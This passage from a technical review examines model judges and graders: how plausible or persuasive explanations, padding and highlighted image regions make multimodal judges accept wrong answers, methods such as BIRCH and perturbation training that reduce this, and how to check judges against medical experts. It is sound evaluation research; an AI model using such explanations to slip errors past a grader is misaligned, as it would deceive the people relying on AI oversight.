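To test more directly whether length explains the bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding what it already said, without adding information. They kept the pairs whose answers then differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, and LLaVA-1.6-34B's from 60.2 to 36.7. Length therefore accounts for between about a sixth and two-fifths of the bias in these models.

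The remaining informativeness bias may be overestimated, because padding can make an answer worse. The padded answer was usually the less informative one, so a judge that penalized repetition would have rejected it more often, which would have looked like informativeness bias. Shortening the longer answer without removing any facts would help check this. The results still suggest that a word limit would only partly solve the problem in MM-CRITIC, where longer critiques tend to get higher marks.

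### Changing only the explanation

Pairs of answers differ in many ways at once. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem with JUPE, a benchmark in which a judge evaluates one answer at a time. Only the explanation changes, so any change in the verdict must come from the explanation or from chance.

JUPE has 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke false descriptions. In the main set of 180, GPT-5.4 mini answered the questions in the ordinary way and got 96 wrong and 84 right. The other 70 questions are easy, and GPT-5.4 mini answered them wrongly on instruction. It also wrote the explanations, which are 80 to 100 words long and come in three main kinds:

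- a *plain explanation*, written afterwards to justify the answer;
- a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote together with the answer;
- a *persuasive explanation*, which uses one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts.

Fourteen judges labelled each answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Cai and colleagues count the first two labels as rejection and the other two as acceptance.

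When wrong answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of them on average. They rejected 29.7 percent when the answers came with a plain explanation and 28.6 percent when they came with a chain of thought. Persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain ones, at 29.9 percent, and the amount of persuasive rhetoric in an explanation had zero correlation with its effect. Even an explanation that isn't written to manipulate a judge can therefore make it less likely to reject a wrong answer, and most models now explain their answers.

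Judges also reversed some of their most confident verdicts. After calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a judge accepted the same answer 36 to 39 percent of the time when it came with a plausible explanation. This happened only 10 percent of the time when the explanation gave no reasons, so random variation explains little of the change.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3 percent to between 56.4 and 56.7 percent, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. With plain explanations, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and 9 more of the 84 right ones, a net loss of about three correct verdicts in 180.

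The effect on accuracy therefore depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If the changes in the two rates stayed the same, plain explanations would raise accuracy by about 6 points when 20 percent of answers were wrong and lower it by about 8 points when 80 percent were wrong. If a developer's model is usually right, the judge's accuracy could improve even though the judge misses more of the model's mistakes.

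### Discriminability and the decision criterion

A judge that accepts more right answers and more wrong ones may have become worse at telling them apart, or it may just have become more lenient. Cai and colleagues distinguish these two possibilities with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. The theory assumes that each answer looks more or less correct to the judge, and that the judge accepts answers that look correct enough to pass a cut-off. Right answers look more correct on average, but some wrong answers look more correct than some right ones.

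*Discriminability* (*d′*) is the distance between a judge's average impressions of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. It is zero when the judge cannot tell them apart. The *decision criterion* (*c*) is the position of the judge's cut-off for accepting an answer, relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative *c* means that the judge leans towards acceptance.

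Let *R* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *F* the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

*d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = ½[*z*(*R*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, and *z*(0.16) is about −1 because 16 percent of the curve lies more than one standard deviation below the mean.

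Without explanations, the average rates are *R* = 0.424 and *F* = 0.233, so *z*(*R*) = −0.19 and *z*(*F*) = −0.73. This gives *d′* = 0.54 and *c* = −0.46. With plain explanations, *R* = 0.297 and *F* = 0.126, so *z*(*R*) = −0.53 and *z*(*F*) = −1.15, which gives *d′* = 0.61 and *c* = −0.84. The table shows the same calculation for every kind of explanation, including two controls.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
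|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty (control) | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| From another question (control) | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Cai and colleagues calculated the measures for each judge and averaged the changes, which gives slightly different figures. Plausible explanations lowered *c* by 0.39 to 0.45, clearly more than chance would produce. They raised *d′* by 0.04 to 0.09, which could easily be chance. On average, the explanations made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

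The theory cannot show why this happened, because two possible causes would produce the same numbers. A judge might apply a lower standard whenever an answer comes with an explanation, or it might keep its standard while the explanation makes both right and wrong answers look more convincing.

A *d′* of 0.54 is also low. Even with the best possible cut-off, a judge with that value would get only about 61 percent of verdicts right on a balanced set. The questions were hard for these models, which answered 52 percent correctly on average. All but one of the judges that had a reasoning setting ran with it off or at the minimum. Stronger models that reason at length could do considerably better.

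### What the controls show

The empty explanation was a fixed paragraph about "carefully examining the image" that contained no claims about the picture. It made the judges slightly stricter, so adding a paragraph is not enough to make them accept an answer. The other control attached the reasoning from another question on a similar subject. All 14 judges became stricter, and they rejected more than half of the correct answers.

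Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that an explanation has to support the particular answer to persuade a judge. The second control also shows that the judges did not assess the answer separately from the text around it. The prompt told them to decide whether the final answer was correct, yet an irrelevant explanation made them reject many correct answers.

Cai and colleagues also replaced the picture with a blank image for 11 of the judges. Without explanations, these judges rejected wrong answers more often than right ones by 16.7 percentage points when they saw the picture, but by only 5.6 points when they saw the blank image. *d′* fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation. So the judges were using the picture, even though a paragraph of text could change their verdicts.

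Explanations that point to the picture can mislead judges more than plain ones. On a separate set of 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5 percent with a plain one. Adding a red box around the object that the wrong answer named lowered the rate to 50.3 percent. The box showed where the object was but gave no evidence that it was the right one. A critic that marks regions of a picture to support its claims could mislead a grader in the same way.

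The main results may also understate the effect in ordinary use, because JUPE presents the answer and the explanation in separate fields. When Cai and colleagues merged them into a single response for six open-weight judges, the explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 percent of the scale, compared with about 14 percent when they were separate.

### Two judges that did not become more lenient

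Most of the judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer. With plain explanations, the share of wrong answers that Gemini rejected rose from 61.5 to 67.7 percent, and Luna's share rose from 28.1 to 38.5 percent.

Gemini was the best of the 14 judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a *d′* of about 1.6 without explanations. Its criterion rose by about the same small amount whether the explanation was plausible or empty, so the reasons given seem to have had little influence on it. It was the only judge with reasoning set to "low" instead of the minimum or off. Its general ability or the extra reasoning could explain this resistance, and the experiment does not separate the two.

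Luna was much weaker to begin with. Without an explanation, its *d′* was only about 0.17, so it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Plain explanations raised this to about 0.67, but the empty explanation also raised it, by 0.29, so the gain did not come only from useful information in the reasons. On the separate set of everyday scenes, explanations made Luna reject fewer wrong answers, as they did with most judges. The main set has only 96 wrong answers, so Gemini's change amounts to six verdicts and Luna's to ten, and neither result is firm evidence of immunity.

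### Failing to see and failing to check

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how often judges misread a picture and how often they fail to apply what they can see. The judge compares a correct answer with a copy in which a visual detail, such as a colour or the number of objects, is wrong. When the judge fails to prefer the correct answer, the researchers ask it the original question directly. If it answers incorrectly, they count the failure as misperception. If it answers correctly, they count the failure as *anchoring* on the text.

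| Judge | Misperception | Anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

More than half of the first two models' errors came from anchoring, and better visual perception alone would not have prevented those errors. Both models did better when the copy contained bad reasoning as well as a wrong visual detail. They were fairly good at rejecting answers that read badly, but worse when an answer read well and contradicted the image.

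JUPE's easy questions support the same conclusion. The judges answered 93 percent of them correctly and, without explanations, rejected 84 percent of the planted wrong answers. Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to 77 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every one of these questions correctly but still accepted about 6 percentage points more of the wrong answers when they came with persuasive explanations. The average drop in rejection rate on the easy questions was roughly half the drop on the main set, so knowing the answer seems to protect a judge only partly.

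### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues tried to make judges use what they see. In the simplest version, the judge first answers the question, then uses its own answer as a reference to compare the other two. This helps when the more informative answer is wrong, but the reference is often too short to cover everything in the answers. In one case, the judge's reference correctly identified red street signs but did not mention that they stood at the entrance to the street. The judge then treated that true detail as speculation and rejected the better answer.

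Their main method, called BIRCH, builds a fuller reference from the answers themselves:

1. The judge checks each answer against the picture, corrects mistakes and removes claims that the picture does not support. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" if the exact model is not visible.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one, which Zou and colleagues call the *anchor*.
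3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

The anchor should now confirm or correct every detail in the original answers, so the judge has no reason to reject a true detail only because its reference is short. Like LookBack, the method makes the model look at the picture again for particular claims before it gives a verdict.

These are GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent. The last column is the average of the two groups, which is the accuracy to expect on balanced data.

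| Method | Overall | More informative answer better | Less informative answer better | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 55.8 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 56.3 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 67.7 |

BIRCH is a substantial improvement that raised GPT-4o above the 68 percent the text-only rule would score. It also improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, although models with weak vision gained less. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, went from 56.2 to 59.5 percent. Judging with BIRCH took about twice as long on a model that Zou and colleagues timed.

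GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the misleading pairs. Sometimes it copied a mistake into its anchor. For a question about a chart, one answer correctly gave 5,200 million likes and the other gave 5.2 million with a longer explanation. GPT-4o wrote the wrong figure into its anchor and then preferred the answer that matched it. In other cases the anchor was accurate, but the judge picked the more informative answer.

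### Training on answers with false visual details

Perception-Judge, the last model in the table of errors, was trained on examples designed to expose anchoring. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* starts with correct answers and leaves the pictures unchanged. For each answer, a model writes one version with a false visual detail but the same style of reasoning, and another with both a false detail and faulty reasoning. The judge has to rank the correct answer first, the one with only a false detail second and the one with both faults last.

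The team trained the judge by reinforcement learning. A perfect ranking earned a reward of 1, a fully reversed one earned 0, and those in between earned one-third or two-thirds. About 3,000 sets of answers were enough to cut the Flex-Judge model's anchoring errors from 14.1 to 7.6 percent. Because the test used the same kind of alteration as the training, the result shows that the judge learned this task but doesn't show how well it handles natural mistakes.

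The gains on ordinary pairs with human labels are much smaller. With ties left out, accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 62.3 to 64.5 percent for Flex-Judge and from 66.3 to 69.1 percent for Qwen3-VL-4B. In a comparison that used 10,000 training examples of each kind, training on ordinary preference pairs raised Flex-Judge's accuracy to 64.1 percent. Training on the altered answers raised it to 64.4 percent with the same type of reward and 64.8 percent with the ranking reward. Ordinary training would therefore have produced most of the improvement on these pairs.

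The paper also reports that its judges match GPT-4o at scoring single answers. It gives an average correlation with human scores of 0.466 for the Flex version and 0.439 for GPT-4o, but these averages do not seem comparable. GPT-4o's figure is the plain average of its results on 14 datasets, while the Flex version's average calculated the same way is 0.35.

### Warnings and solving the question first

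Adding a sentence to the prompt is much cheaper than training a judge. Cai and colleagues tried five such sentences on ten judges, using persuasive explanations:

| Explanation and added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
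| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Telling judges to be conservative recovered 6 of the nearly 16 points lost. Most of that came from two small Gemma models, which each gained more than 20 points but also began to reject many more right answers. The other eight judges gained 2 points on average. *d′* calculated from the average rates is close to 0.5 with or without the instruction, so the instruction mainly makes judges stricter. Hiding the explanation similarly makes the judge catch more wrong answers but reject more right ones, so a builder has to decide which mistake is worse.

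Asking judges to work out their own answer first recovered about 3 points, but the test was weak because the prompt also told them to output only their final choice. Most had little or no hidden reasoning, so they had nowhere to work out an answer. A fair test would have the judge solve the question in a separate request, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4, before it sees the answer being judged or its explanation.

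Explanations raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by about 14 percent of the scale when the judges answered immediately, and still by 10 to 12 percent when they wrote out their reasoning first. These were general models told to think step by step, and models trained to reason at length may respond differently.

### Judges that have a reference answer

Critics in MM-CRITIC and VISCO are in much the same position as JUPE's judges, since the answers they evaluate often come with supporting reasoning. JUPE's results therefore suggest that a critic will miss more errors when the answering model explains itself well. Critique accuracy may not show this. In VISCO, for example, every answer comes with reasoning, so the scores include the effect. A benchmark builder could measure the effect by also showing critics the same final answers without the reasoning.

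A correct reference answer should make a grader harder to mislead, because it gives part of what the picture shows as text. Krumdick and colleagues found that correct references helped graders on questions without pictures. Neither Zou and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues repeated their tests with human-written references, so the size of the benefit for multimodal graders is unknown.

Graders may still overrule a reference that contradicts their own beliefs, as Lee and colleagues found, and a plausible explanation might strengthen a mistaken belief. How much a reference helps also depends on the prompt. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, judges improved only modestly when the prompt just included a reference, and more clearly when it told them to choose the output closer to that reference. This instruction suits answers with a definite result, but for open-ended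 answers it could lead a judge to penalise a true detail that the reference left out, as happened with the street signs.

A reference answer also covers only part of a written critique. "Ferrari, Italy" is enough to check which brand a critic named, but not to confirm that the badge shows a horse or the initials "SF". If a critic invented a third detail, the grader would have to look at the picture to notice. VISCO's human explanations of each error reduce this problem. The problem is greater for MM-CRITIC's grader, which could give a more detailed critique higher marks even if some of the detail is false.

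A builder can test a grader for this using critiques that people have checked. The builder adds one fluent but false statement about the picture to a copy of each critique and has the grader mark both versions. The altered version should get a lower mark. Adding a true but unnecessary statement of the same length to another copy would show how much the grader rewards detail for its own sake. Repeating the test with the picture hidden would show whether the grader had used the picture to catch the false statement.

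## Checking a model judge against human experts

Planting a false statement in a critique shows whether a grader notices one kind of mistake. Benchmark builders have to compare the grader's ordinary marks with marks that people gave the same work to find out how often they are right. The best-documented comparisons come from medicine, where several teams in 2026 had people and model judges apply the same rubric to the same answers. Most of these judges graded answers to clinical questions rather than critiques, but the task is similar because both involve deciding whether free text meets a written standard.

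*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used model judges. Where researchers had checked the judge against people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks, so good agreement on one task doesn't remove the need to check the judge on another.

### Collecting the expert judgments

A sound check has five steps:

1. Sample outputs from several models and several levels of difficulty, and include plenty of bad ones.
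2. Have at least two experts mark each output independently with the judge's rubric, without knowing which model wrote it or what the judge decided.
3. Measure how well the experts agree with each other.
4. Measure how well the judge agrees with the experts, using the same statistic.
5. Repeat the comparison for each criterion and each answering model.

MedQADE, a German benchmark of open-ended medical questions, follows most of these steps. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) collected five models' answers to 3,800 questions. For four-fifths of the set, they chose questions on which no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, which gave them more answers that were wrong or freely worded. All ten physicians rated the answers to the same 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers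 to each remaining question, and the tenth physician stepped in when the two did not settle on a label. This design limits the physicians' work while still showing how far all ten agree.

Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, checked their judge only on answers by GLM-5, and Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, checked theirs only on answers by Claude Opus 4.7. Neither check could show whether the judge is more lenient with some models than with others.

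Experts can also be unreliable. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, gave six medical experts 200 answers each, 15 of which were the same for everyone. They removed one expert whose marks on the shared answers were inconsistent with the others', and they discarded 167 items whose questions were unclear or invalid. Such cleaning is reasonable, but removing a dissenter always raises agreement, so builders should set the rule for removing experts before they see the marks.

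### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items that two raters label the same way. Like critique accuracy, it can make a judge look more reliable than it is when nearly all the items pass.

*Cohen's kappa* allows for agreement by chance. If *pₒ* is the raw agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater passes an item, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

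*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the "pass" and "fail" classes, so both count equally even if one is rare.

Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 950 of 1,000 items. They agree on 925 passes and 25 failures and disagree on the other 50 items, so raw agreement is 95 percent. They would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5 percent, of items by chance, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only 0.47. The F1 score is 0.97 for passes but 0.50 for failures, because the judge found half of the items that the expert failed.

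The table compares this judge with one that passes everything. It includes *Gwet's AC1*, which has the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates.

| Measure | Judge that finds half the failures | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
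| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Zhou and colleagues chose AC1 for MedRealMM because kappa is unstable when most labels are the same. With few failures in the sample, a handful of verdicts can change kappa a lot. But AC1 gives the useless judge in the table a slightly higher score than the other judge. Sampling more failures would be better, as would reporting how many of the good items and how many of the bad items the judge labelled correctly.

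In MedQADE, pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1 percent of the answers by the small model Gemma 3 4B and on 82.9 percent of those by the larger Gemma 3 27B. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the small model, at 0.618 compared with 0.656. Only about 14 percent of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians who rejected nearly all of them would have agreed most of the time anyway.

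These measures suit verdicts such as pass and fail. For marks on a scale, such as MM-CRITIC's 0 to 10, researchers often report a correlation. A correlation shows whether the judge and the experts put critiques in a similar order, but a judge that marks everything two points too high can still correlate perfectly with the experts. Researchers should therefore also report the average difference in marks.

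### Expert agreement as a ceiling

A judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. If two physicians often differ over whether an answer is correct, no judge can match both of them all the time.

In MedQADE, the average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. The best of nine model judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority verdict of all ten physicians. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than a physician, because individual slips tend to cancel out in a majority verdict, making it easier to agree with than one person's. Philipp and colleagues therefore compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709, slightly above the judge's.

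The judge's 95 percent interval runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so it could be somewhat better than a typical physician or clearly worse. The weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, reached only 0.327. The physicians could decline to rate an answer outside their expertise, and the comparison leaves those cases out. On the hardest questions, the median physician declined about 14 percent of the time, whereas Gemini 3 Flash never declined.

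*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's text-only benchmark of health conversations, uses macro F1 for the same purpose. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. On this measure, GPT-4.1 scored above the average physician in five of seven themes.

The largest comparison comes from *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. Two separate groups, one of 90 physicians and one of 45, marked answers by 11 models to 250 cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. Macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.772. Since the physicians passed roughly half of the criteria, this means that even with detailed criteria the groups agreed on only about 77 percent of decisions, with a kappa of about 0.54.

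GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main grader, agreed with the two expert groups about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with an average macro F1 of 0.759. Yet it passed only 36.9 percent of the criteria, while the groups passed 51.0 and 54.3 percent. A judge with this level of agreement can still give scores about 15 points too low if it is consistently strict, because its disagreements with the experts mostly lower the total, while the experts' disagreements with each other partly cancel out.

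Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' decisions. Its macro F1 was 0.826, so it agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other. It had learned the standard physicians typically apply, and applying that standard consistently can produce this higher agreement without making the model a better judge of medicine than a physician.

The test was also easier than it might seem, because the training and test answers apparently concern the same 250 cases. Although the test answers came from models that were not in the training data, the judge may have already learned how physicians apply the criteria for those cases. A test on new cases would show how much of the gain carries over.

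### Where judges and experts disagree

The table sets out the main results. The first four rows come from studies without images.

| Study | What the judge graded | Judge | Judge's agreement with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Answers to German medical questions | Gemini 3 Flash, best of nine | Kappa 0.694 | Kappa 0.709 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answers to Chinese clinical cases | GPT-5.1; trained Qwen3-8B | Macro F1 0.759; 0.826 | Macro F1 0.772 |
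| Lasik and colleagues | Answers to Polish exam questions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kappa 0.649 | Kappa 0.921 on 15 shared answers |
| Du and colleagues | Answers to physicians' requests about patients | GPT-5.4 mini | 95.4% raw agreement | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | Replies to patients who had sent images | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 | AC1 0.81 to 0.83 | Not reported |

The judge's task was easier in the fourth row, where agreement was 95.4 percent, than in the other rows, where the results were much lower. PhysAssistBench tests whether a model can help a physician by searching health records and questioning a simulated patient. The judge could see the correct data from the records, so many of its decisions only required comparing values. The human judgments came from eight trained annotators with experience in clinical AI and language research, not from physicians. Agreement was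 lowest, at 91 to 94 percent, on whether an answer made proper use of earlier turns in the conversation.

Du and colleagues do not report kappa, but we can estimate it roughly. The answers they checked came from a model that met about 70 percent of the criteria on the full benchmark. If the judge and the annotators both passed 70 percent of the items, chance agreement would be 58 percent and kappa about 0.89, so the imbalance between passes and fails does not fully explain the raw agreement. This is good evidence that the judge can check answers against a record, though it tells us little about its clinical judgment.

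The Polish study shows most clearly why judges and experts differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270 of 743 answers, and the experts accepted 220. Together with the kappa of 0.649, these counts imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers that the experts had rejected, almost a third of all those it accepted, and rejected about 33 that they had accepted.

To find the reasons, a senior physician examined 74 answers on which one expert had disagreed with seven other model judges, all of which had reached the same verdict. Three had an outdated official answer. Among the other 71, a few patterns kept recurring:

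- In 14 answers, the expected information was there, but unnecessary extra text contained an error. The experts rejected all 14. The judges tended to accept an answer once they found the expected content.
- In 20 answers, the model had answered a reasonable reading of the question that differed from the official one. The experts accepted 19, while the judges usually rejected them for not matching the reference.
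- In 14 answers, the model had used medical terms that do not exist. The experts rejected 12, and the judges mostly let such terms pass.

Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judges relied more on surface overlap with the reference answer. The cases come only from disagreements, so they do not show how often judges make these mistakes overall. The second pattern is also less certain than the first, because only 7 of its 20 cases remain without the marks of the expert whom the team later removed. All 14 cases of errors in extra text remain.

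A grader that scores critiques by their overlap with a reference critique will score a critique too high if it names the known error but adds a false one, and too low if it finds a real error the reference missed. People checking the grader should therefore mark separately whether a critique finds the known error and whether its other claims are true.

An overall figure can hide such differences between criteria. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), six physicians marked model-written second opinions from 0 to 3 on criteria such as factual accuracy, management and safety, without knowing which model had written each one. The team tuned the judge's instructions for each criterion on one set of cases and tested them on another.

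Tuning lowered the judge's average error on the test cases from 0.86 to 0.78 points. The error for factual accuracy fell from 1.22 points with the best starting instruction to 0.63 with the tuned one. The error for safety rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07, and the error for the quality of the final conclusion stayed at 1.67, which is very poor on a four-point scale. Giving every text a mark of 1.5 would produce an average error of at most 1.5 points, although the published measure also includes a penalty for unusable results. A builder who saw only the overall average would not know that the judge's marks for the final conclusion were nearly worthless.

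### Checking a judge when the task includes images

The agreement figures from the text-only studies probably overstate how well a judge would agree with human experts on a multimodal critique benchmark. Those studies measure how well a judge compares one text with another, not whether it notices that a fluent statement contradicts a picture, which is where multimodal judges are weakest.

MedRealMM contains 5,620 real online consultations in which patients sent photographs, test reports or scans. Models write the doctor's next reply, and a model judge marks it against criteria that physicians have refined. Positive criteria describe what a good reply should do, and negative ones describe harmful or unsupported content. To check the marking, a physician panel and three judges applied 1,797 criteria to Claude Opus 4.7's replies in 200 cases.

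Agreement between each judge and the physicians ranged from 0.81 to 0.83 on AC1, and agreement between the judges from 0.87 to 0.89. Zhou and colleagues describe these as comparable, but every pair of judges agreed more closely than any judge did with the physicians. All three judges were also stricter than the physicians, giving Claude 49.3 to 52.7 percent where the physicians gave it 59.5 percent. A majority vote among the judges would therefore not have removed the difference, and their agreement with each other is poor evidence that they are right.

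The difference came mainly from the positive criteria, where GPT-5's agreement with the physicians was 0.768, compared with 0.920 for the negative ones. The higher figure does not show that the judge catches dangerous advice, because if most replies contained no harmful content, a judge that never reported any would also have a high AC1. Readers would need to know how many harmful statements the physicians found and what share of those the judge also found.

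It is also unclear how much the judges used the images. The published grading prompt has fields for the patient's details, the dialogue, the reply and one criterion, but none for images. A criterion, like a reference answer, can state what the image shows, and then the judge only has to compare two texts. In that case, the study is stronger evidence for using detailed written criteria than for the judges' ability to interpret images.

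There is much less evidence for critiques of visual answers. VISCO reports only a small check of its grader, and MM-CRITIC reports no such check. A benchmark builder could adapt the medical design by having experts look at each picture and mark every factual claim in a sample of critiques as true or false. Comparing the experts' marks with the grader's would show directly how often the grader accepts false claims about a picture.

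### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If a builder knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula can correct the pass rate the judge reports. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let *θ* be the true share of good answers, *q₁* the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *q₀* the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's passes consist of the good answers it recognises and the bad ones it misses, so its observed pass rate is

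*p* = *q₁θ* + (1 − *q₀*)(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q₀* − 1) / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 72 percent of a model's answers, and a comparison with experts has shown that it judges 95 percent of good answers and 70 percent of bad answers correctly. The true share of good answers is then (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.65, or about 65 percent. In 1,000 answers, about 646 would be good and 354 bad. The judge would pass 614 of the good ones and 106 of the bad ones, for a total of 720, which matches the 72 percent pass rate.

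The result is only as precise as the two error rates. If the 70 percent came from 100 bad answers, the real figure could plausibly be from 61 to 79 percent, and the corrected rate would range from 59 to 69 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval with the corrected score, and a method for dividing the expert labels between good and bad answers so that the interval is as narrow as possible.

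The denominator measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When it is small, the correction magnifies every error. For example, the judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment accepted about 77 percent of right answers and rejected 42 percent of wrong ones when they saw no explanation. Their denominator would be 0.19, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate would become an error of about five points in the corrected rate.

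*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly identified 87.1 percent of the similar pairs and 96.8 percent of the others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. When similar pairs are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can noticeably inflate the judge's estimate of how common they are. If the judge called 5 percent of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2 percent.

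### When error rates differ between models

Using one pair of error rates for every model assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on each model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this *judge invariance*. The study of reviewers made a similar assumption, which it calls "plausible but untested", when it applied error rates from AI-written reviews to pairs of human-written ones.

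Suppose models A and B both have an observed pass rate of 72 percent. The judge catches 70 percent of A's bad answers but only 55 percent of B's, because B's come with more convincing explanations. Correcting for the judge's error rates on each model gives a true pass rate of 65 percent for A and 54 percent for B. If the judge's error rates on A were used for both models, B would also appear to be at 65 percent.

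A shared correction can't fix an unfair ranking either. It applies the same straight-line formula to every model, so it widens the gaps between scores without changing their order. In the example, an observed gap of 4 points would become about 6. If the judge favours some models, the correction will increase their unfair advantage.

A judge's error rate probably depends on which model wrote the answer, since judges miss more errors by stronger models and most are more lenient when given a plausible explanation. In ClinConsensus, even the two groups of physicians agreed less about some models' answers than others, with macro F1 ranging from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. They often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something important unstated, such as when to seek emergency care. Some of the variation may come from the physicians, since different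 people marked different models' answers.

A judge may also favour its own answers. In MedQADE, four of five models passed their own answers more often than judges from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Philipp and colleagues treat this as self-preference, but a judge that is lenient with all models would show the same difference. A clearer test would compare how lenient each judge is with its own answers and with other models' answers, measured against the physicians' labels.

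The safer approach is to have experts label a sample of every model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* contrasts the shared correction with one such method, *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, this method takes the judge's pass rate on all of a model's answers, adds the experts' pass rate on the labelled sample, and subtracts the judge's pass rate on that sample. If the judge passes 72 percent of all the answers and 68 percent of the sample, and the experts pass 60 percent of the sample, the estimate is 72 + (60 − 68), or 64 percent.

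This requires more expert labelling, because labels for one model can't be reused for the next. With 18 critics, as in MM-CRITIC, 100 labelled critiques per critic would mean 1,800 expert judgments. The same calculation also works for average marks on a 0 to 10 scale, so it could correct critique scores as well as pass rates. A builder with a smaller budget could label samples only for critics whose scores are close together and for any critic from the same family as the grader.

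## What the results say about overseeing AI with AI critique

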